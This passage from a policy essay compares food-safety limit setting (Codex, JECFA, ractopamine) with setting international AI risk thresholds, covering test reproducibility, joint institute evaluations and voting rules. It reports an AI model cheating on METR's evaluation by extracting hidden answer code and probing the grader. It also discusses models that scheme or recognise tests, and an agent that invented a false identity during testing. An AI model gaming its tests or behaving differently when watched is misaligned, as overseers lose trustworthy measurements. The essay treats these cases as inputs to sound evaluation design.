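A test score could replace the dose, but an uncertainty factor would then make little sense, because a model that scores 6% does not carry a tenth of the risk of one that scores 60%. The risk may also rise in jumps. A model that can complete nine stages of a ten-stage attack might be little help to an attacker who cannot do the last one, while a slightly better model might help a great deal.

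Attackers also adapt. Ractopamine affects the heart the same way whether or not Codex publishes a limit, but a criminal who cannot use one AI model can look for another, or choose a target with weaker defences. Defenders use AI too, so the advantage may shift to either side. An estimate based on past attacks can become wrong once attackers and defenders respond to the model it was meant to assess.

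The effects of an AI model also depend on its safeguards and on the tools people connect to it. The same model may refuse a request in one product and answer it in another, or become more capable when it can run laboratory equipment, whereas pork with 10 µg/kg of ractopamine is much the same everywhere. A limit would therefore have to state which model version, safeguards and tools it covers. Evidence about AI models also goes out of date faster. JECFA could rely on data from its six volunteers for years because the drug did not change, but a trial of one AI model provides little evidence about its successor.

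Reactor safety engineers estimate the probability of accidents that have hardly ever happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods for doing this assume engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Engineers can hardly do that for a general-purpose AI model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

An AI body can still give a reason for each part of its safety margin, as JECFA did. It would have to allow for users more skilled than those in its trials, much as JECFA allowed for people with heart disease.

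### Interim limits based on judgement

Supporters of an early AI limit can reply that other fields also rely on judgement, as JECFA did for its extra factor of 5 and ICH did for its short-study factors. The nuclear industry commonly asks experts to estimate probabilities when data are scarce. An accident may also happen while regulators wait for better data. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

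This is a good argument against waiting for certainty, but judgement plays a smaller part in those other limits. JECFA applied its factor of 5 to a dose researchers had measured. With AI, experts would have to use judgement to set the main number as well as the margin. JECFA set no acceptable intake in 1992, when it had no harmless dose to start from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that expert elicitation may be necessary for rare and severe harms, but finds that its proper use and limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

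The Boston trial provides a rare check on such judgements. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed. They may still have been right about the ratio between the groups. They expected the AI group's success rate to be 2.25 times the internet group's, and the trial's interval for the main result extends to 2.62.

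Large expert panels are feasible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, who estimated how severe various AI harms might be over five years. A large panel makes the result less dependent on any one person, but it does not correct a mistaken assumption that most members share.

An interim AI limit seems defensible if the body that sets it says which numbers are judgements, publishes the range of estimates and fixes a date for review. Such a limit could reasonably trigger more testing or stricter safeguards, but it would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

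### Limiting abilities or limiting risk

A body could avoid much of this estimation by limiting what a model can do, for instance through the precursory capabilities that Pistillo wants to standardise. These are necessary skills that build on one another from basic to dangerous, so a limit on an early one gives some warning.

His example is scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims of its own. A model that cannot tell a test from real use, for instance, cannot deliberately behave well only during tests. Testers can check whether a model can tell the two apart without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which makes precursor limits especially attractive for loss of control.

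Such limits have drawbacks. They ignore safeguards, so they treat a model available only to vetted hospitals the same as one that anyone can download. Many precursor skills also have good uses, which a limit could restrict. And if attackers can reach the same result without that skill, a model below the limit may still be dangerous.

A limit on risk deals with these problems directly. Developers get credit for effective safeguards, and governments can compare the limit with those they accept elsewhere. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But to apply a risk limit to AI, a regulator has to estimate the baseline risk, how much the model adds to it and how attackers will behave, and all three are uncertain.

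The two kinds of limit can be combined by using risk estimates to help decide where to set a capability threshold, as Anterola and colleagues do, following earlier work by Koessler and others. For example, a body might require extra safeguards for any model that can carry out a whole network attack without human help, and use a risk model to check that this threshold is not far too strict or too lax. Today's risk models might reveal a hundredfold error, but they cannot distinguish a multiplier of 1.1 from one of 1.3.

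## Getting the same test result in different laboratories

A limit on a test score is of little use if two competent laboratories can put the same model on different sides of it. Suppose several countries adopt a limit of 64%, and one laboratory scores a model at 61% and another at 67%. The model could then be sold freely in one country but need extra safeguards in another, although both apply the same rule. Developers would also learn which laboratory gives lower scores and take their models there. JECFA avoided this problem with ractopamine by setting the limit for muscle at a level ordinary laboratories could measure reliably. AI testers do not yet know how small a difference they can measure.

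### What has to be fixed

An AI score describes a model under particular conditions, and a change in any of them can move it.

| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may update a model under the same name, and a hosting company may run a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refuses a dangerous task scores as if it could not do it |
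| Tools | A model that can run code or search the internet can do more, and may also find the answers online |
| Time and spending | Longer reasoning and more attempts usually raise the score |
| Prompting effort | Testers who spend weeks improving their instructions get more out of a model |
| Scoring rule | The rule settles who grades the answers, how many attempts count and what counts as cheating |
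| Reporting of uncertainty | Without a margin of error, nobody can tell a real difference from chance |

The number of attempts alone can change a score enormously. A model that solves a task on 30% of its attempts scores 30% if testers take the average. If one success in ten attempts is enough, and the attempts are independent, it scores

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Both figures are correct. The first applies to an attacker who gets a single chance, and the second to one who can try again after each failure. A body that sets a limit has to say which figure the limit refers to.

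The margin of error also depends on the number of questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute on the industry ministry's website, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so the result can't show whether the model is above or below an 80% limit. By the usual formula, testers would need about 1,350 questions to narrow the margin to two percentage points either way, far more than most dangerous-capability tests have.

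### One model, three results

In June 2026, the evaluation group METR published its measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

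GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed how METR would check the final one. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Against a limit of 40 hours |
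|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

The 40-hour limit is hypothetical, but the scoring rule alone would determine whether the model passed under any limit between 12 and 70 hours. The intervals add further uncertainty, since the lowest estimate's interval reaches 40 hours and the middle estimate's runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

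The case for counting cheating as failure is that a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. But breaking into the system that holds the answer also takes skill, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks might want to count it. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating is less neutral than it sounds, because models don't cheat at random. When METR did this, it lost all its data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

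METR does not consider any of the three figures "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities, and it regards 270 hours as far outside the range its tasks can measure. It also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might have seen a different amount of cheating. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement seems sensible, but a regulator could not have reached it by comparing a score with a limit.

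### Three rounds of joint testing

Government institutes have tested models together since late 2024, mainly to find out why their results differ. In the first round, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public tests that were already too easy for leading models, because they wanted to study the method. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores:

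| Institute | School maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples before each maths problem and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight examples. When the institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together, they found that the results differed because their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and because they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they fixed this, the results nearly agreed.

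The reading test results also differed, but in this case nobody had made a mistake. The test was scored with F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompts. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. That gap is more than twenty times the stated margins of error, which evidently did not cover the choices each laboratory had made. If the limit had been 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

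In the second round, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). Another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages until the reviewers found errors in the grades for several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, even within one language. For a separate set of cyberattack tests, the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved much of the work of reconciling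 results afterwards.

The third round tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the first, agents faced tasks involving fraud or leaks of private data in nine languages, and two AI models graded their behaviour. One grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human reviewers counted as partial compliance.

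In the second set, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one condition at a time. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since both models did far worse on the harder of the two collections. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. When the teams removed a tool for running commands or Python code, the models often found another way to do the same thing but used much more text. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit.

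According to the report's detailed analysis, raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made Model E perform worse but hardly affected Model F. The summary at the end of the report swaps the two models, probably by mistake, and a laboratory that relied on the summary would optimise the wrong one.

Scores on the hacking tests also depend heavily on the scoring rule. For 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier collection, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A rule that required one success would have given it credit for all 45, while a rule that required success on all ten attempts would have given it credit for none of them.

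### The 2026 guidance

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who test models for governments and companies.

The network says evaluators should always score every model's answers by the same criteria. They may adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may keep another from doing its best. But two laboratories that each look for the best prompt will probably find different ones and get different scores, as the Americans and British did in 2024. The network asks evaluators to record each change and its effect so that others can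 see how they reached a score, but it does not say how much effort they should put into adapting the test to each model.

The network suggests splitting each test into three parts so that evaluators don't tune their prompts to the questions they report on. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, improve their prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. This is sound practice, but it leaves few questions for the final score when a test is small. Cybench, the harder collection of hacking puzzles, has only 40 questions, so about ten would remain. A model that solved five of those ten would have a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 76%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more.

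Evaluators should also record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the code, all settings and whether safeguards were on. They should run each question several times, compare a sample of the automatic grades with human grades, report uncertainty, and read the transcripts for cheating and technical faults. If a result differs substantially from one published by the developer or others, evaluators should find out why.

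The guidance covers only tests that software or an AI model can grade. It excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of agents, of safeguards and of how much a model helps people. These tests matter most for the capability thresholds in company policies, and METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was a test of an agent. UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next.

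The network has not settled some practical questions, such as whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough or what a laboratory with little money should do first. In February 2026 it listed five other open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members had not agreed on whether a test needs an explicit account of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators should prioritise, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. The question about harm matters a great deal for a threshold, because without such an account nobody can explain why the limit is 64% and not 30%.

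### Recognised tests and faulty questions

Different laboratories may all get the same misleading result if a model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use. The result might understate the risk if the model hides an ability or refuses requests it would otherwise carry out. It might also overstate the risk if the model does something harmful because it treats the situation as an exercise. In the network's third round, one agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly.

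Evaluators can report when a model writes that it thinks it is in a test. But the network points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. Realistic tasks help make tests harder to recognise. In the third round, an imitation of the software site GitHub fell short of this because it did not accept commands that work on the real site.

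Test questions that are on the internet can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization instead of ability.

Faulty questions usually lower the score. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software repair tasks. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved every task correctly could lose up to 16 points and might never trigger a limit set at 90%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. A model that reproduces the original solution may pass a faulty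 check that rejects other correct solutions, so a less capable model can score higher than a more capable one.

The institutes found similar faults on a smaller scale. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a download that the test computer could not make, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of technical faults like these in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of the affected puzzles could still be solved another way, so the effect on the scores is unclear. Seah and colleagues suggest checking that every task can be solved and considering leaving out those that repeatedly run into faults.

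### What a shared programme would need

A shared programme would first need tests that developers have not seen. ISED proposes that impartial organisations, such as the network's members, hold back part of each test set. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones has probably trained on them. The share to hold back is still disputed, but it would have to be large, because a developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The secret questions would also need replacing from time to time, since a company could see them whenever a model is tested on its own servers.

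The laboratories would also need a reference model, which would serve some of the same purposes as WHO's ampoules of pooled plasma. It should be an open model with fixed weights, so that each laboratory can run an identical copy. Before testing a new model, a laboratory would run the reference model and compare its score with the agreed value. Singapore's first maths result would have failed this check.

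A reference model is more useful for finding faults than for correcting results. Laboratories can rescale their antibody results against WHO's standard, but they cannot do the same with AI test scores, because a laboratory that underestimates an old model's performance by 10% may underestimate a new one's by 40% if the new model depends more on good tools. If the reference model never cheats, testing it will not reveal whether two laboratories would treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in the same way. The programme would need several reference models and would need to replace them as the leading models improved.

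Proficiency tests would check the laboratories themselves. Chemists have long used them. An organiser sends the same sample to every laboratory, and each reports its result without knowing the others'. The organiser then calculates

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

A z between −2 and 2 is usually acceptable, and anything beyond 3 in either direction counts as a failure. If the accepted value for the 2024 maths test is 95.8, the average of the three final scores, and the allowed standard deviation is an illustrative 1.5 points, Singapore's first result has a z of −3.9, which is a failure. Its corrected result has a z of 0.3, which is acceptable.

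On the reading test, the same calculation gives 3.2 for the American team and −3.0 for the British team, with Singapore close to the average. The American and British teams would both fail, though neither had done anything wrong. There is no correct value for a laboratory to find until the organiser specifies how much effort to put into the prompts. The body that sets the limit would have to include that amount of effort in the limit, for instance as a number of working days and a computing budget.

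Proficiency tests would also show how much results from good laboratories usually differ. If they often differ by five points, a second laboratory should check any result within five points of the limit before anyone acts on it.

None of this helps if only the developer can test a model before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning. A second laboratory would need the same access to repeat the measurement, and the developer would have to keep the same versions available for as long as anyone might dispute the result.

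To get access, METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal teams approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. A laboratory whose results decide whether a product can be sold would instead need a legal right to access the model and to report its findings to the regulator, with trade secrets removed only from the public version.

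### Secret tests and outside checks

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain correct instructions for making one, and a full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would help others do so. Publication also spoils a test for later models. But outsiders found many of the faults described above because they could see the questions, the code or the answers. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public, and the three institutes could explain their maths results only after sharing code and transcripts. Faults in a secret test may last for years, and a company whose model fails the test will have reason to suspect that it is faulty.

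ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for different readers. The public would learn the purpose of a test, how evaluators built and checked it, and how uncertain the result is, and perhaps see a few harmless sample questions. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings about their own models so they can fix any weaknesses.

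Giving the developer access to the test questions is difficult because it has the strongest reason both to look for mistakes in the test and to train on the questions. An independent reviewer could examine them on the developer's behalf, with a duty not to pass them on. The testing body could also publish old questions once it had replaced them, so that critics could at least judge its past work. Publishing old questions would suit coding tests better than weapons tests, where an old question may be as dangerous as a new one.

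When a limit has legal consequences, a second laboratory that did not write the test should have full access to it and repeat it. More people would then know the questions, but that risk seems acceptable if the second laboratory is already cleared to handle such material. Requiring clearance does restrict the work to a few well-funded institutes. A smaller country would have to rely on their results, much as food ministries rely on JECFA's reading of studies the ministries cannot see.

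## Choosing the experts, the members and the decision rule

A country that relies on another country's AI tests will want to know who chose the testers and whether it had any say in setting the limit. Governments can settle both questions when they design the body, but the more people the body hears from, the more slowly it will decide.

### What makes a limit legitimate

Political theorists distinguish legitimacy from approval. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in a 2006 article on global institutions, treat it as a right to rule. An institution has this right if it is justified in issuing rules and the people it addresses have reason to follow them even when they dislike a particular rule. A government that applies an institution's limit only because it would have chosen the same number anyway is not recognising the institution's right to set it.

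The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for such a right. Input legitimacy comes from giving the people affected a say, and output legitimacy comes from rules that solve the problem. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from an open and accountable procedure between input and output.

A body can have one of these without the others. If a few scientists at an AI company privately picked the limit that would save the most lives, the result would be excellent, but nobody else would have had a say in it or a way to check it. A conference of 190 governments could give each one a vote, follow its own rules and still adopt a limit too lax to prevent any harm.

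Cazzini (2019), in *Food Trade and Standards in the SPS Agreement*, describes similar tests for standards that affect states without their individual consent. The tests cover who took part, whether the process was open and impartial, and whether the result is effective. The policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead calls a standard legitimate if a broad range of interested parties helped to make it and the relevant countries endorse it, which comes close to equating legitimacy with participation.

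Poorer countries seem content with Codex texts, even though they have had much less part in writing them. Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025) reports that more than 80% of respondents, from richer and poorer countries alike, said the texts mostly or completely met their main needs. The respondents presumably already work with Codex, though, so the survey may have missed those who gave up on it.

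### Who assesses the evidence

Few people are qualified to sit on an AI panel. When Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for their ransomware study, only nine took part. A standing panel would also need biologists and risk modellers.

Many of the best candidates work for, own shares in or hope to join the companies whose models the panel would assess. These companies also hold most of the evidence, including unpublished test results. The panel would know too little if it excluded these candidates and companies altogether, but letting them write the conclusions would defeat its purpose.

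A workable compromise is to let company scientists submit evidence and answer questions but exclude them from drafting the panel's findings. Anyone who owns shares in a developer, or has drawn a salary from one in the past two or three years, could not be a member. Researchers with weaker ties, such as a small grant, would declare them publicly. These rules would still miss outside evaluators that take no money from a developer but may need the developer's permission to test its next model, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

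Member states can also bring evidence to a standards body directly. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) examines how Codex revised its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for babies over six months and young children. Codex can ask an independent expert meeting for advice, but member states can also submit their own data, which often reflects what industry has given them. The paper found it unclear how Codex judges the competence and independence of experts outside its own advisory body. Strict rules for an AI panel would achieve little if a government could present a developer's study directly to the committee that votes.

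The panel should publish disagreements among its members. Suppose seven of nine experts would set a limit at a test score of about 60% and two would set it at 40%. A report that gave only the median, 60%, would omit that two qualified people consider that limit dangerous. Publishing their reasons has legal consequences, because the WTO's 1998 hormone ruling allows a government to base a stricter rule on a minority view from respected scientists. Some governments would therefore depart from the common limit, but for reasons the majority had seen and could answer. That seems better than having the argument arise for the first time in court.

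### Two answers on glyphosate

WHO seemed to contradict itself on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. In March 2015, its cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016, the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which does for pesticides what JECFA does for veterinary drugs, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

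The two groups had answered different questions. IARC judges hazard, or whether a substance can cause cancer. It found sufficient evidence that the weedkiller causes cancer in animals and limited evidence, from studies of exposed workers, that it does so in people. Its categories rank the strength of the evidence and do not estimate how many cancers to expect. The joint meeting judged risk, which also depends on how much people take in. It could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but it did not expect the amounts in food to cause cancer in people. It kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 milligrams for a 60 kg adult, which is a thousand times the allowance for ractopamine.

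Both conclusions can be true, but the distinction between hazard and risk does not explain the whole dispute. In November 2015 EFSA also assessed the hazard and found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The rules on what counted as evidence affected the answer too. EFSA used unpublished company studies, which IARC's rules exclude, and assessed the pure substance, while IARC also considered studies of the commercial mixtures that farmers spray.

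The argument soon turned to the experts. The *Guardian* reported in May 2016 that Alan Boobis, who had chaired the joint meeting, was also vice-president of the European branch of a research institute that had received money from Monsanto, the main maker of glyphosate. Boobis replied that his role there was unpaid. His earlier work for JECFA had also troubled the WTO judges in the hormone case. Critics of IARC objected to Christopher Portier, a specialist it had invited to its meeting, who later worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto. These ties don't prove that either conclusion was wrong, but they meant each side could dismiss the other's science without examining it.

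AI experts could easily cause the same confusion. One panel might report that a model can carry out a network attack unaided, while another finds that releasing it to 50 vetted firms adds almost no expected harm. The first finding concerns a capability threshold and the second a risk threshold. The body should decide beforehand which kind of finding leads to a limit, and state the question the panel was asked at the top of every report.

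The body also has to decide what evidence to accept. If it followed IARC and used only public material, it would lose most of what developers know about their own models. If it accepted confidential studies, as EFSA does, outsiders would have to trust the body's reading of them. It could also accept a company's unpublished result only if an independent laboratory has repeated it, which takes time and requires access to the model.

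### Who turns up at Codex

Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, counted the listed attendees of more than 850 Codex meetings held between 1963 and 2015. The paper is a preliminary draft, but its counts are unusually complete.

| Yearly average | Before 1995 | After 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| States taking part | 74 | 144 |
| Their delegates | 974 | 2,449 |
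| Non-governmental organisations taking part | 37 | 76 |
| Their delegates | 103 | 366 |

Both groups grew, and the share of attendees from non-governmental organisations, most of which are in effect industry associations, rose from about 9% to about 13%. The gap between large and small delegations also widened. These figures fit the claim that the WTO treaty made governments and companies take Codex more seriously, but they do not prove it, because attendance was already rising during the trade negotiations that began in 1986, and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia created new states in the meantime.

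The ten states most involved in Codex over the whole period were the United States, Canada, Australia and seven European countries. Industry was most heavily represented where it had most at stake. GIFAP, an association of agrochemical manufacturers, sent an average of ten delegates to meetings of the committee on pesticide residues, more than any government did.

*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives more recent figures for the Codex committee on food labelling. It covers the meetings from 2016 to 2023, when the committee was writing guidelines for front-of-pack nutrition labels. On average 61 countries attended, about a third of Codex's members. High-income countries made up 47.9% of those attending and low-income countries 4.9%, or three per meeting, although about 14% of the world's countries were low-income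 in 2016.

Health ministries supplied only 13.5% of the members of national delegations, while other ministries, such as agriculture and trade, supplied 59.8%. Industry supplied 16.1%, and civil society groups, including those for consumers and public health, supplied 0.9%. Most observers were from industry, 63% according to the study's results and 84% according to its abstract.

Companies sit on member states' delegations to Codex, although Thomas argues that Codex represents those states and rejects the charge that it is an agent of multinational companies. According to New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, only the head of a delegation has the right to speak and vote, but may authorise others to do either. Observers cannot vote, but they can speak in meetings and join the working groups that draft texts, according to *Our role in contributing to Codex standards for alternative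 proteins* by GFI, an observer that promotes substitutes for meat. A company can therefore put its case through an industry association with observer status and also advise a government that votes.

Attendance does not show whose views prevailed. Codex did write the labelling guidelines, and some governments with strong public health positions took part. The wording of an agenda can also affect who attends. In 2016 the proposal for new labels appeared under "Other Business and Future Work", and a consumer association complained that many nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda seemed to concern them. If an AI body described an agenda item as vaguely, its few biosecurity experts could stay away too.

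### What money and online meetings changed

FAO and WHO have used a trust fund to help poorer countries take part. Between 2004 and 2015 it supported more than 2,300 participants and trained more than 1,200 people, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. That is about 190 participants a year, or roughly 8% of the average number of state delegates since 1995. FAO records that several delegations wanted to know what difference the fund had made, not just how many people had attended.

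A second fund, launched in 2016, concentrated on what countries do at home before a meeting and paid for 43 projects in 62 countries. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*, low- and middle-income countries have since done more to propose new work, prepare national positions and supply data. This is the organisation's account of its own programme, but the change of approach makes sense, because a delegate who arrives in Rome without data like China's studies of ractopamine can do little more than listen. The fund depended entirely on donors, so poorer countries' participation depended partly on richer countries' willingness to give.

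Online meetings are a cheaper remedy. When the labelling committee met online in 2021, attendance rose by about half for most kinds of participant, but not for civil society groups. Speaking for a network that campaigns on baby food, Rundall (2023) argued in *IBFAN Comments made by Patti Rundall during CAC46* that hybrid meetings would reduce the disadvantage of countries that can't send many people. Hybrid meetings would probably help those countries follow the discussion, but large delegations can also log on, and they would still have the informal conversations at the venue to themselves.

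Travel funding would let poorer members attend an AI body's meetings, but to contribute they would also need a team that can run a model and read the transcripts. A body that wants them to contribute would have to pay for the staff and computing, preferably from a compulsory charge on developers or members.

### A few states or all of them

The policy brief *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could write AI standards together. Its ratings are based on judgement rather than measurements.

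| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| A broad membership like that of ISO's AI committee | Low | High | Low |

The paper argues that safety thresholds suit the first group because like-minded countries share an attitude to risk. This would give the most political decision to the group the paper rates lowest for legitimacy. That is defensible if the limit applies only to the countries that agreed to it, but harder to defend if it determines what a company may release worldwide, since an engineered pandemic would spread beyond the eleven jurisdictions that set the limit. China is also outside the group, so its developers could go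 on releasing models above the limit.

A group small enough to meet around one table would cover most of the leading developers if it included both the United States and China. Its weakness is that both governments want their own companies to succeed. Countries without such companies would bear some of the harm and get less of the profit, so they might reasonably want a stricter limit. Other countries might care more about cheap access to good models and want a looser limit.

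Universal membership would give all of them a vote, but the labelling committee shows that a vote is of little use to a country that does not attend the meetings. Universal membership would also admit many governments that have never tested a model.

The paper recommends running several groups side by side, and the work could be divided between them. States with testing laboratories could write the test methods, where expertise matters most. A wider membership could decide how much added risk to tolerate, since everybody bears it. ICH risked resentment among its newer members. An AI body could avoid some of this by giving every later member the right to reopen the limit, though not the test method, within a year or two of joining.

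### Consensus, majority or weighted votes

Codex votes on a standard only if consensus fails. When members of a committee disagree, the chair may invite them to meet informally and look for a compromise, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Information for delegates*.

Consensus gets harder to reach as a body grows. Suppose each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed limit. The chance that all n members accept it is 0.95^n, which is 57% for 11 members, 28% for 25 (the size of ICH) and about 0.006% for the 189 members of Codex. Real bodies do better because governments negotiate, and because consensus usually requires only that nobody objects strongly enough to stop the decision. Members can also let a text pass and record their disagreement. The law firm Keller and Heckman notes that members expressed several reservations when the Commission adopted texts at its 49th session.

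Delays caused by a lack of consensus are partly a result of procedure, because a body chooses how much consensus to require. In a report that Thomas quotes, the Commission denied that the procedure was to blame for delays and named the main obstacle as "lack of consensus on controversial issues".

| Rule | Speed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slow on anything disputed, since a few determined members can hold it up | High, because nobody has lost |
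| Simple majority | Fast | Weak among the losers, who may be nearly half |
| Two-thirds majority | Slower, since a third of the members can block | Better, because fewer members have lost |
| Weighted vote | Fast if the states with most votes agree | Good among those states, weaker among the rest |

The two most disputed Codex votes would have failed under a two-thirds rule. The ractopamine limits got 69 of the 136 votes cast and would have needed 91, and the hormone standards got 33 of 62 and would have needed 42. Supporters of those standards would say that such a rule would have let a third of the members block a sound scientific conclusion indefinitely. That is a drawback, but passing the standards by narrow majorities did not persuade the EU to open its market either.

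Weighted voting gives more votes to the members that matter more to the result. In the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on a country's financial contribution. The United States has about 16% of them, and since the most important decisions require 85%, it can block those decisions alone. An AI body could weight votes by the computing power of a country's developers. This would give the most votes to the governments with the strongest commercial reason to keep the limit high, as if Codex had given extra votes to the countries that make ractopamine.

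The EU's Council uses a double majority for many decisions, requiring 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. An AI body might require two-thirds of all members and also a majority of the states that host frontier developers. If only two states host them, both must agree, so each has a veto. Even without the veto, a limit that either state rejected would not bind its developers at home, so the rule is less unfair than it looks. Other countries could still bar those developers' models from their markets, and a simple majority might be enough for the body to recommend this.

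### Should scientists decide how much risk is acceptable?

Many people who design such bodies hold that scientists should estimate a risk and politicians should decide whether to accept it. A toxicologist knows more than a minister about what the feed additive ractopamine does to the heart, but has no special knowledge of how much extra risk cheaper meat is worth. Unlike the toxicologist, the minister can be voted out by the people who would bear the risk.

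Codex partly reflects this view. Its principles on the role of science also let members consider "other factors", such as constraints on production in developing countries. Food Compliance International's *Codex to explore its statements of principle on role of science* (2022) reports that a sub-committee began work that year on guidance for applying the principles, to help members find consensus on controversial issues.

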